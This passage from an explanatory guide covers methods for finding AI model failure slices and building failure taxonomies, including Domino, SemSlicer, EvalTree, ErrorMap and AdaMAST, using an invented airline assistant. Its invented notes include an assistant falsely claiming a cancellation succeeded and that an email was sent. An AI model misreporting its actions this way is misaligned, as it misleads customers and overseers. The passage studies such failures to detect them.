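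Yu and colleagues later compared their method with Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on the Domino team's benchmark. The table shows precision-at-10, the percentage of the top ten items in a group that belong to the planted slice.

| Type of slice | Spotlight | PlaneSpot | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 32.3 | 26.1 | 36.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare | 28.7 | 18.1 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
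| Noisy labels | 43.2 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

This is clear progress, but even the best method's top ten contains about four or five items from outside the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) still uses Domino as a baseline.

A benchmark of this type can include only slices that somebody has already labelled. Yu and colleagues themselves note that the labels may overlook failure patterns. Domino's 36% recovery rate therefore doesn't mean it would find 36% of the dimensions missing from a coverage matrix. Those could well be harder to find, since the people who labelled the data didn't think of them.

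### What people conclude from a cluster

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these groups help people reach correct conclusions. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in photographs and used the photographs of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups. A baseline produced another 20 by picking random photographs in which the model had missed the object.

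Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning took part. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each group. For each group, a student looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors marked, described where they thought the model underperformed, and selected the photographs that fitted the description. These descriptions gave 180 hypotheses.

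Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Hypotheses correct | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
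|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. The 44 unchecked hypotheses weaken the study because many are probably about rare situations, where a discovery tool would be most useful.

PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to summarise as Domino's but led to many more false conclusions. Across both methods, the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis did not predict whether it was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Participants also described the same group differently. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, and all three disagreed for 30%.

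A coherent group can mislead because these methods select for errors. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of all conversations, and the dataset contains 300 refund claims in Hindi, of which it also fails 10%. That gives 30 failures and 270 successes. A method that searches for errors might return 20 of these claims, including 18 failures. Readers will notice that all 20 are refund claims in Hindi and conclude that the assistant can't handle such claims. But the same description fits 268 successes they didn't see. The 18 failures may have something else in common, such as a change of mind, or nothing else.

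Some participants wanted to see more photographs than the 20 in the group, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to check a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counter-evidence, because people tend to look for examples that support what they already believe.

### Testing the description on every matching item

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. Testers supply a dataset and a description, such as "the customer changes their request". SemSlicer turns the description into a yes-or-no question, optionally adds a few labelled examples, and has a language model answer the question for every item. The testers can then compare the failure rate among all the matching items with the rate among the rest. In the Hindi example, they would see all 300 refund claims.

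Keyword search, the obvious alternative, misses too much. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 5.9% of the items about location. A careful pattern that included "walk", "far from" and "near" found 65%, but writing it required reading 30% of the correct items first.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members in four datasets. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a slice contains most of the right items and few wrong ones. The average score was 63% with a simple question, 72% with examples labelled by a stronger model, and 76% when a person also edited the instructions. Labelling 6,000 online comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

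The tool did worst on small slices. In the online comments, where each slice made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of the data, the best setup averaged 59%. This matters for the travel assistant because users change their minds in 4% of conversations, and a slice that nobody has thought of may well be rarer.

Labelling errors usually make a real difference in failure rates look smaller. If the assistant fails 30% of the items that truly match and 5% of the others, a slice in which 70% of the items truly match will have a failure rate of 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%, which is lower than 30% but still high enough to reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues found that SemSlicer, despite its labelling errors, identified all seven slices on which a model did significantly worse.

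SemSlicer also flagged one slice by mistake. On hate-speech tests about gay people, the model's true accuracy was 70.6%, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but its accuracy on SemSlicer's version of the slice was 63.8%. SemSlicer may have included tests about trans people, on which the model's accuracy was only 53.3%. Before relying on a result, someone should read a sample of the items the tool put in the slice and a sample of those it left out.

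### Confirming it on fresh items

As with suspicious cells, the testers need fresh items to check a suspected slice. They should first write down a description of the slice, then apply it to conversations that were not used in the clustering.

Testing more candidate slices also raises the number of failures needed to confirm each one. Suppose the clustering suggests 20 slices, and the testers collect 30 fresh items for each. With an overall failure rate of 5.3% and a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, a slice needs at least seven failures to be confirmed. A slice with a true failure rate of 60% will almost always reach seven, but one with a rate of 20% will reach it only about 39% of the time, so an unconfirmed slice isn't necessarily safe.

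Even a confirmed difference may have another cause. For example, customers who change their minds also have longer conversations, and the length may be causing the failures. *TRUE* (2026) uses a more direct test on mathematics, logic and code problems. It adds a suspected condition to problems the model solved and removes it from problems the model failed. For the travel assistant, the testers could take 30 successful conversations and insert a change of date, then take 30 failed ones and have the customer give the final date at the start. They should also rerun the failed conversations unchanged, since some will pass the second time by luck.

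### Clustering the failures of language models

Most of the evidence above comes from image classifiers. A language model's output rarely fits into a fixed set of classes, so newer methods usually start from a pass-or-fail result for each item.

EvalTree arranges the items in a benchmark into a tree. A language model first writes a short description of the ability each item tests. EvalTree embeds these descriptions and splits them repeatedly with K-means, and a language model then summarises each branch. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on a mathematics benchmark's problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on its geometry problems that need trigonometry.

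To find weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if accuracy is also below the threshold on all its sufficiently large sub-branches. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations within it, EvalTree moves down the tree and reports "abstract algebra" instead of "algebra", so developers know more precisely what to fix.

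Zeng and colleagues do not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance. But on a separate test set, they found that EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and comprehensively than the methods they compared it with, including TextDiff.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, rather than by their text. If the same seven models fail two tasks, the tasks may need the same skill even if one is about biology and the other programming. Saban ran 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed, and represented each by its pattern of passes and failures, giving its text a small weight. This produced 25 clusters, most of which combined tasks from more than one benchmark.

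Saban then tested whether such clusters help diagnose a new model. For each of the 18 models, he built a taxonomy of clusters from the other 17, then used a limited number of tasks to estimate how the clusters rank by the remaining model's weakness on them. Kendall's τ measures how well the estimated ranking matches the true one, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Number of tasks | Random choice | Balanced across benchmarks | Uncertainty sampling | Spread over the taxonomy |
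|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The taxonomy clearly helped with 50 tasks, but its advantage was gone by 100. With 500 tasks, it did about as well as random choice, within the margin of error, while uncertainty sampling, which chooses the tasks whose results are hardest to predict, recovered the order perfectly. Building the taxonomy also requires running every task on many models first, so the method suits a team that repeatedly tests new models on the same benchmarks.

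The comparison favours the taxonomy to some extent, because the "true" order ranks the taxonomy's own clusters. The clusters are also somewhat uncertain. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled in more than half of the pass-or-fail table with averages. He says he chose the balance between results and text using a standard measure of cluster separation, but his figures show better separation at other settings. He does not claim that a taxonomy built from weaker models would carry over to much stronger ones.

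Clustering can also point to a failure dimension that wasn't in its input. Saban applied the method to 363 conversations with five leading models, using only the passes and failures, not the length of the conversations. One cluster contained 162 conversations that every model failed. Most of these were six turns long, the maximum in the dataset, compared with 26% of all the conversations.

An airline with only one assistant could build a similar table from previous versions of the assistant or from several candidate models. But a table of passes and failures can't separate two kinds of task that every model fails. The 162 conversations might contain several different problems.

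Researchers have also asked whether failures fall into a few large groups. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested this with simple filters that recognise invalid output. For one small model writing a specialised type of code, the best three of 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors, and one of those three only rejected operators that don't exist, of which it listed three. All 20 together caught about 74%. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a review of other studies, also finds that a few categories account for most failures. These results are encouraging for fixing the most common failures, but clustering won't necessarily find the rare ones.

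The number of clusters is also not a simple measure of how many ways a model can fail. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.86) between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and takes this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. That may be true, but an algorithm may also produce more clusters because it has more failures to group.

### Properties the vectors leave out

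Suppose the testers embed only the first message of each conversation, which is usually enough to identify the request. Two conversations that open with "I need a flight to Lisbon on Friday" then have identical vectors, even if one customer switches to Saturday three messages later, so no clustering of these vectors can separate them. If customers change their minds equally often across all requests, no cluster will stand out, just as no cell of the matrix did.

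Embedding the whole conversation is better but may not be enough. The vector might mostly represent destinations and request types, and the change of date might have little effect on it. EvalTree could lose the property before the embedding step, because it instructs the language model not to mention an item's specific content when describing the ability it tests. A misspelt request and a correctly spelt one might well get the same description.

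Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much the choice of embeddings matters by changing them while keeping Domino's clustering the same. With simulated models on natural images, precision-at-10 was 0.57 for CLIP embeddings, about 9 points lower for embeddings from a model trained on images alone, and 23 points lower for those from an untrained network. With trained models, the internal representations of the classifier under test did nearly 15 points worse than either CLIP or image-only embeddings. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, perhaps because a model that relies on chest drains has to represent them somewhere, but may not represent a property it overlooks.

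Adding the model's errors to the vectors, as Domino does, only partly solves this. It can group the failed conversations. But if the content vectors don't represent the change of mind, the group won't include the successful conversations that also have one, and no phrase chosen using those vectors will describe what the failures share.

The testers can cluster the same conversations several times, using vectors made from the whole text, then from the log of the assistant's searches and bookings, and then from simple counts such as the number of messages. The log might reveal the changes of mind quickly, because the assistant searches for two different dates. But each additional set of vectors produces more candidates to confirm, and someone has to remember to save the log.

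Named properties are easier to interpret, but they limit the search. *Beyond Metadata* warns that groups found in a model's internal vectors may not tell clinicians what failed or why. It instead uses properties that developers choose beforehand, such as image quality, and estimates them from the image itself. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) observes that most slice discovery methods either divide up a space of vectors or combine attributes from a preset list. If neither the vectors nor the list captures the change of mind, the 120 failures it causes will be scattered among the clusters, and the testers will have to find the pattern by reading the conversations.

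## Building failure categories by reading outputs

Open coding means reading outputs one at a time and writing notes on what went wrong, without a preset list of categories. Axial coding means sorting those notes into groups and naming each group. Both terms come from qualitative research, according to Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring and evaluating AI applications. The named groups are the failure categories, and they often reveal a dimension missing from the matrix.

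hamel.dev's *AI Evals* advises against writing the categories before reading outputs, because reviewers with a detailed list of criteria can become so focused on checking each item that they overlook everything else. In its example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires, and only someone who reads a few of the conversations realizes how frustrating this is for the customer. Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a good answer as they read, which *AI Evals* calls criteria drift.

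### Taking notes

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure for product teams. A domain expert reads traces, complete records of a session that include messages and tool calls, and writes an open-ended note about each problem. For the airline, the best reader is probably an experienced customer service agent, who would recognize a promise of a refund that doesn't exist, while an engineer might see only a polite and fluent answer.

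The notes should describe the problem and leave its cause for later. Suppose a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. hamel.dev says the reviewer should record the missing link even if the software cannot fetch it. It also reports that reviewers who leave causes for later write better notes and review more data.

Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones. If the travel assistant reads "Saturday" as "Friday", it will search the wrong day, quote the wrong fare and book the wrong flight, and noting each error separately would count one mistake four times. But this rule also omits unrelated later failures, so it undercounts those that tend to happen late, such as the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI described in long exchanges. Husain and Shankar say reviewers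 can record every independent failure if they have time. The airline's reviewers probably should, because they already suspect that long conversations go worse.

### Six notes and three categories

Here are six invented notes on the travel assistant.

| | Note | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer switched from Friday to Saturday after seeing a flight. Assistant booked Friday. | Acted on a withdrawn request |
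| 2 | Customer asked to cancel two tickets, then decided to keep one. Assistant cancelled both. | Acted on a withdrawn request |
| 3 | Promised a full refund on a non-refundable ticket. | Stated a rule the airline doesn't have |
| 4 | Said a second suitcase is free. The airline charges for it. | Stated a rule the airline doesn't have |
| 5 | Said the booking was cancelled. The cancellation tool had returned an error. | Reported an action that didn't happen |
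| 6 | Said it had emailed the new itinerary. The log shows no email. | Reported an action that didn't happen |

A tester who marked all six conversations "poor answer" would know that the assistant had failed six times but not how to fix it. The three categories probably have different causes, and they suggest different fixes. The developers could make the assistant repeat the current request before it acts, give it the fare rules, and write a program that compares its claims with the log.

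Sorting the notes by topic would be no better. Notes 2 and 5 are both about cancellations, but one describes a misunderstood customer and the other a broken tool. A "Cancellation problems" category would combine these two failures and repeat a request type already in the matrix.

The first category also leads to the missing dimension. Testers can compare notes 1 and 2 to see what the two customers had in common, and "changes request midway" is an obvious answer. The third category suggests a dimension for whether the airline's systems are working during the conversation, which has nothing to do with the customer. Both dimensions are still hypotheses, and as with clusters, the testers have to check how often the assistant succeeds under the same conditions.

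### Which conversations to read, and when to stop

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare five ways to choose traces:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Random selection | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| Clustering by content, then reading some from each cluster | The result depends on the features and the clustering |
| Extreme values, such as the slowest sessions | They may have nothing to do with quality |
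| Flags from an automatic evaluator | It favors problems it already knows how to find |
| Negative user feedback | It misses problems that users don't report |

They recommend starting near the top of this list and relying more on the targeted methods later, while keeping some random traces in every batch. User feedback would come especially late for note 3, because that customer has no reason to complain until the refund fails to arrive.

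In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend annotating at least 30 traces before accepting any suggestions from software, and at least 100 in total. They advise stopping when more traces neither reveal new failure categories nor change existing ones, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.

This is a rule of thumb, not a statistical estimate of what remains. At the rates used earlier, the assistant fails after a change of mind in 2.4% of all conversations. A random batch of 30 would contain no such failure 48% of the time, and a batch of 100 about 9% of the time. A careful reader could therefore reach saturation without seeing this failure.

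Some categories emerge only after the reader has gone through the first traces, so those traces haven't been checked for them. The *error-analysis* instructions from skills.sh (2026), which AI agents use to guide people through this process, address this by having the reader label every trace against the finished list before calculating failure rates.

Teams also have to repeat the reading when the product changes. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. Between cycles, it suggests reading 10 to 20 a week, mostly outliers such as unusually long conversations.

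### Failures that the metric counts as successes

Reading only the conversations that a metric has flagged can miss whole categories of failure. Suppose the airline's dashboard flags a conversation if a tool returns an error or the customer asks for a human. Of the six conversations above, it might flag only the fifth. In the first, the assistant found a real flight and booked it without a tool error, so the dashboard counts it as a success. Someone who read only the flagged conversations would find just one of the three categories, and might conclude that the cancellation tool was the airline's main problem.

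Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, took 17 command-line tasks that an agent had attempted five times each with mixed results, and had a model check all 85 attempts against a list of failure categories. The median failed attempt showed four categories, and the median successful attempt showed three.

So successful attempts had nearly as many recorded problems as failed ones. Some of those problems may not matter, because an agent can make a mistake and then correct it. In another of their experiments, models had to predict whether attempts at mathematics problems had succeeded. They became less accurate when they first had to check each attempt against every category, because they found real problems and predicted failure even when the final answer was right. A person who reads successful conversations also has to judge whether the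 customer would care about the problems they find.

### ErrorMap

Reading is slow, so researchers have tried to automate both kinds of coding. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use this procedure:

1. An analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, receives a task and an output that the benchmark's metric marked wrong. It also receives the reference answer, if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
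2. The model lists what a correct answer requires and checks the output against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words.
3. The model receives the labels in batches, proposes categories with descriptions, revises them after each batch, and reviews the final list.
4. The model assigns each label to a category. It can then repeat steps 3 and 4 within a category to create subcategories.

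The first two steps correspond to open coding and the last two to axial coding. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also stop at the first major error, for the same reason as Husain and Shankar.

ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy of 17 failure categories, built by applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, which cover general reasoning, medicine, tables, tool use and code. ErrorMap was run on a sample of about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or roughly 7,000 in total. This took about three hours. A person who spent five minutes on each failure would need almost 600 hours.

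The largest category was "missing required element" (15.6% of errors), which occurred in 82 of the 83 models. "Specification misinterpretation" was second (11.5%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers pay too little attention to both. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

They tested the results in several ways, using Qwen2.5-72B as a second model to check the first one's work.

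| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the errors that fit one of the 17 categories | 95.2% |
| Accuracy of analyses: share of explanations the second model accepted | 91.1% |
| Accuracy of categories: how often the second model preferred the assigned category to a random other one | 92% |
| Robustness: share of categories found again with a larger sample and a reworded prompt | 88% |
| Robustness: share found again with a smaller sample and a smaller model | 52% |

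The coverage figure is less impressive than it looks because it was measured on the same errors used to create the categories, and because broad categories can fit almost any error. For example, a taxonomy with the single category "poor answer" would have 100% coverage.

The accuracy test for categories is also easy. Random guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong, as when the choice is between "computation error" and "inappropriate refusal". The test rarely includes harder choices, such as whether a booking for the wrong day is a "missing required element" or a "specification misinterpretation".

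The robustness results are mixed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt for individual errors and read 100 of the resulting comparisons. In a quarter of them, the error identified was different, and most of the rest differed only in scope or detail. The smaller run found most of the common categories but had none for factual errors, misuse of tools or inappropriate refusals, all of which would matter to an airline.

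The ErrorMap paper also compares its results with the manual classification of GPT-4o's errors from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two distributions were similar, but the manual classification put 10% of the errors in "other", while ErrorMap had no such category. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because ErrorMap's instructions forbid vague categories like "Other" and allow the model to ignore ambiguous items.

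ErrorMap also inherits the metric's mistakes. In one example, a user asks what the drug Tasmar contains. The model correctly names the active ingredient and explains what the drug does, but the reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, so the metric marks the answer wrong and ErrorMap labels it "Omission of Required Ingredient List". A pharmacist reading the exchange might not have recorded a failure. The opposite mistake is worse for discovering failures, because ErrorMap never examines an answer that the metric wrongly marks correct.

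### Taxonomies that adapt to one system

Cemri and colleagues' method, AdaMAST, builds a separate list of failure categories for each AI agent system. It fixes only three headings. System-level failures concern the software around the agents, role-specific failures concern one agent's job (such as a checker that approves everything), and domain-specific failures concern knowledge of the task. The method then works as follows:

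1. A model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain and the agents' roles. Ordinary software picks out signs of trouble such as loops and tool errors.
2. The model suggests broad priors, which are system-level and domain-specific failures that seem likely for this sort of system. It keeps a suggestion only if it finds evidence in the traces. Role-specific failures come directly from the traces.
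3. Further checks merge duplicates, remove unsupported categories and look for gaps.
4. Four models independently label traces that they haven't seen. If they don't agree well enough, the method edits the list and tries again.

Step 4 shows that models can apply the list consistently. Cemri and colleagues distinguish this from showing that the list is correct. In 203 recorded runs, the median list shrank from 24 candidates to 20 categories.

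Across six domains, the failure lists for any two domains shared an average of only 14% of their combined categories. This supports the idea that a general list will miss failures specific to one system, although some of the gap may come from different names for the same failure. When Cemri and colleagues compared only broad types of failure, the overlap was 50%.

They tested the lists as feedback for improving agents, comparing them mainly with MAST, a fixed list of 14 types of failure that members of the same team had earlier drawn from hundreds of annotated traces. The table shows some of the results.

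| Use of the list | No list | MAST | Adaptive list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning an agent system (655 olympiad problems) | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Self-checks by SWE-agent (50 programming tasks) | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Self-checks by Claude Code (150 sessions) | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Choosing the best of five attempts (89 command-line tasks) | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |

"No list" means free-text criticism in the first two rows, no added checks in the third, and a general-purpose verifier in the last. For redesigning agents, the adaptive list beat free-text criticism by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points on all five benchmarks.

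The advantage over MAST is less certain. For SWE-agent it is one task out of 50, and most of the improvement came from having any list of named failures. The olympiad result comes from a single run. In the last row, a list built for olympiad mathematics did slightly better (74.2%) than the list built for command-line tasks, so this gain doesn't show that the categories suited the system. Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the selection software around the list. When they used mismatched lists to redesign agents, accuracy did fall, but only by the equivalent of one or two questions out of 40.

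### Should a model propose the categories?

Neither of these systems requires a person to read traces to produce the categories. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) summarizes a session in which Shankar presented a different approach. A person reads and annotates examples, and the taxonomy is based on those annotations. Software updates the taxonomy, checks earlier examples for each new pattern, and chooses what the person should read next. The software's instructions, *error-discovery* (skills.sh, 2026), restrict it to interactive sessions.

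The sources here all agree that software should help search thousands of traces, but they disagree about who should write the first categories. Husain and Shankar argue that early suggestions from a model can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that depend on the product or on what its users would consider a good experience.

This is plausible, but their evidence is professional experience rather than a controlled comparison, and hamel.dev describes its advice as "sharp opinions" that won't hold everywhere. The automated systems have far more measurements, but most are either one model's judgment of another or scores on tasks with checkable answers, and neither measures how many failures the list omits.

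Cemri and colleagues came closest to comparing a model's list with a human one. They used 117 agent traces that four software engineers had annotated with a handwritten list of 20 categories. A panel of models then labelled the traces twice, once with the handwritten list and once with the model-written list from AdaMAST. Agreement with the engineers was 0.52 with the handwritten list and 0.68 with AdaMAST's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher agreement without the engineers' own list is a good result for automation. But the comparison covers only three broad areas of failure (reasoning, planning and system), and the models could get no credit for finding a failure that the engineers didn't mark.

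Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested omissions more directly. They took 4,900 mathematics problems that people had labelled with school standards, and found the standards on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. They then checked whether automated methods could describe these known weaknesses, using the errors of five models on these problems and of GPT-3.5-turbo on another benchmark.

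One method that just prompted a model with the errors came close, but an earlier method based on clustering did not. A single prominent weakness was no easier to find than several. These models are old, and the weaknesses are types of problem rather than types of wrong output, so newer models might do better at building failure categories. Still, the results show that an automated method can overlook a pattern behind a large share of the errors.

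The designs of the two systems also suggest what a model's own list may leave out:

- **Details of the product.** ErrorMap's instructions prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". Notes 3 and 4 would probably become factual errors too, in the same category as a wrong capital city, and the airline wouldn't learn that its fare rules were the problem. AdaMAST avoids this by including domain-specific categories.
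- **Rare failures.** ErrorMap allows at most 25 categories at each level, and the categories that changed between its two larger runs were mostly infrequent ones.
- **Failures the model doesn't expect.** AdaMAST looks for evidence of the failures it has already suggested. Its other checks may catch some of the rest, but a model is less likely to look for a problem that it wouldn't think of.
- **Rules that nobody wrote down.** Suppose the airline's staff always waive the change fee after a death in the family. An assistant that charges the fee has followed its instructions, and nothing in the trace is visibly wrong. Only someone who knows the custom would write a note.

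People can make some of these omissions too. A customer service agent might never look at the log and so miss notes 5 and 6. To use both methods, the airline can have someone annotate at least 30 conversations, including some that the metric counts as successes, and then run an automated system on the rest. Before adding any new category the system proposes, the person should read several of the conversations behind it. If the system lacks one of the person's categories, the testers should search for more examples instead of deleting it.

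## Revising the taxonomy and checking its labels

The testers now have a failure category, "acted on a withdrawn request", and they suspect that customers trigger it by changing their request midway. They can make this trigger a dimension of the coverage matrix, but they should first check that it raises the failure rate.

### From a failure category to a dimension

The hypothesis has to be specific enough to test. In this case, it is that the assistant fails more often when the customer changes the request, even if the change doesn't make the conversation longer or the final request harder. The testers then write pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the customer changes the request. In one version, the customer asks for a Friday flight to Lisbon, sees what the assistant has found, and switches to Saturday. In the other, the customer asks for Saturday from the start, sees a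 flight, asks whether it includes a meal, and then books it. Both versions have the same number of customer messages and should end in the same Saturday booking, so one automatic check can grade both.

Suppose the testers run 40 pairs and get these (invented) results:

| | Passes without the change | Fails without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the change | 15 | 1 |
| Fails with the change | 23 | 1 |

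The assistant fails 24 of the 40 conversations with a change of mind (60%) and two of the 40 without one (5%). The 16 pairs with the same result in both versions don't show which version is harder. In the other 24 pairs, the assistant fails only one version, and in 23 of them it is the version with the change. If the change made no difference, the assistant would be equally likely to fail either version in each of these pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million. An 8–2 split among ten such pairs would be inconclusive, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time by chance.

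The pairs can also help the testers choose the values of the new dimension. Suppose that in half of the pairs the customer changes the request before the assistant searches for flights, and in the other half the customer changes it afterwards. If 18 of the 23 failures come from the late changes and five from the early ones, "no change, early change, late change" is probably a better set of values than "yes or no". If the testers noticed the difference only after seeing the results, they should confirm it on new pairs.

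Adding the dimension triples the matrix from 180 cells to 540. The existing written items all belong under "no change", so the testers can keep them. If they use the 20-case pairwise set, ten more cases (one for each request type with each kind of change) can cover every pair that includes a change of mind. Measuring the failure rates takes many more items.

If the difference doesn't hold, the testers keep the category for grading and look for another trigger. Some categories may have no trigger in the customer's messages. "Reported an action that didn't happen" probably depends on whether a tool returned an error, so its pairs should differ in the tool's response. Another failure, stating rules the airline doesn't have, might occur at the same rate in every kind of conversation, in which case it needs a fix but not a dimension.

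### Add, split, merge, redefine, retire

A matrix and a list of failure categories both need revision as evidence comes in. The same five operations apply to both.

| Operation | Sign that calls for it | Travel example | Old labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | "Other" grows, or readers keep writing the same note | "Charged a fee that staff would waive" | Everything in "other", and a sample of the passes |
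| Split | One category needs several different fixes, or results vary widely within one cell | Refund claims for cancelled flights, for illness and for a child | Everything in the old category or cell |
| Merge | Two categories nearly always occur together, or graders keep confusing them | "Wrong date" and "wrong day of the week" | None, since software can combine them |
| Redefine | Graders interpret the definition differently | Does "you should get your money back" count as promising a refund? | The category and those closest to it |
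| Retire | The product no longer allows it | Payment in points, after the airline ends its points scheme | None, but keep them on record |

Variation within a cell justifies splitting the cell only if it is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a cell has 30 refund claims, ten for each of the three situations in the table, and the assistant fails none of the claims in the first situation, one in the second and eight in the third. If the nine failures were scattered at random, eight or more would fall in the same situation only about once in 5,000 tries. The testers still need new items to confirm the split, as with any suspected slice.

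Before merging two categories, the testers should count how often each occurs without the other. When the assistant acts on a withdrawn request, it usually also quotes the wrong fare, because it has priced the wrong day. But it may also quote wrong fares to customers who never changed their request, and merging the categories would hide those errors.

An "other" class can reveal a gap only if graders use it. *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 28 errors that occur when models translate mathematics into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Three of its categories are catch-alls for errors in the assumptions, in the conclusion or in a supporting definition. Every error is in one of these places, so the taxonomy covers every possible error by design. Its coverage therefore can't show that a category is missing, but a growing number of errors in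 the catch-alls might.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2025) draws on earlier work that lists comprehensiveness and conciseness among the qualities of a good taxonomy. These qualities often conflict, because splitting a category makes the taxonomy more comprehensive but less concise. The paper also proposes a score for whether categories with similar descriptions are close together in the hierarchy, which can help find a category filed under the wrong heading. The score uses only the descriptions, so it won't reveal that two differently worded categories contain the same failures.

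### Keeping scores comparable

Suppose version 1 of the airline's dataset has 500 items and the assistant fails 5% of them. The testers add 200 items in which customers change their minds, and the assistant fails 60% of those. The overall failure rate rises to (25 + 120)/700, or 20.7%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The developers then improve the assistant, and it fails 4% of the old items and 40% of the new ones. The overall rate is now 14.3%, which looks much worse than the 5% in last quarter's report.

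The solution is to run a fixed core of items on every version of the assistant. On the core, the failure rate fell from 5% to 4%, and the testers can report the results for changes of mind separately. The core goes out of date as customers change, and developers may gradually tune the assistant to it, so its score shouldn't be the only one.

Every label should carry the version number of the taxonomy that the grader used. A simple scheme goes from 1.0 to 1.1 when a revision only adds something, and to 2.0 when an existing label changes its meaning. On a chart of failure categories over time, each line should use a single version, so after a revision the testers need to either relabel the old outputs or end the old line and start a new one. They can relabel only if they have saved the full conversations, including the log of the assistant's actions.

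Relabelling can also show whether the definitions are clear. Wang and colleagues had one model insert errors of chosen types into correct statements and another model label the results again. Of the 56,673 errors, 52,521 (93%) passed this check. In a related check by experts, most disagreements concerned the boundaries between categories. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but weaker evidence that the categories match natural errors, because the taxonomy determined which errors the first model inserted. (The team did start from about 2,000 mismatched statements and revised the categories until new examples rarely added a type.)

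### Criteria drift

Even with a fixed taxonomy, graders may change how they apply it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, then writes automatic checks that match the user's grades. The practitioners judged how well a model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

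Drift took two forms. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most items were proper nouns. Another had to reconsider the rule against hashtags after seeing that some outputs repeated the hashtag and others just named the company it referred to. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

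Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades. Grading for consistency in this way makes the labels look more reliable but makes them less accurate.

A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't show how common drift is, but the mechanism is plausible. In the proper-noun example, the failure rate falls partway through the dataset because the rule has become more lenient. Graders should therefore treat their first batch as practice, settle the definitions, and then grade that batch again.

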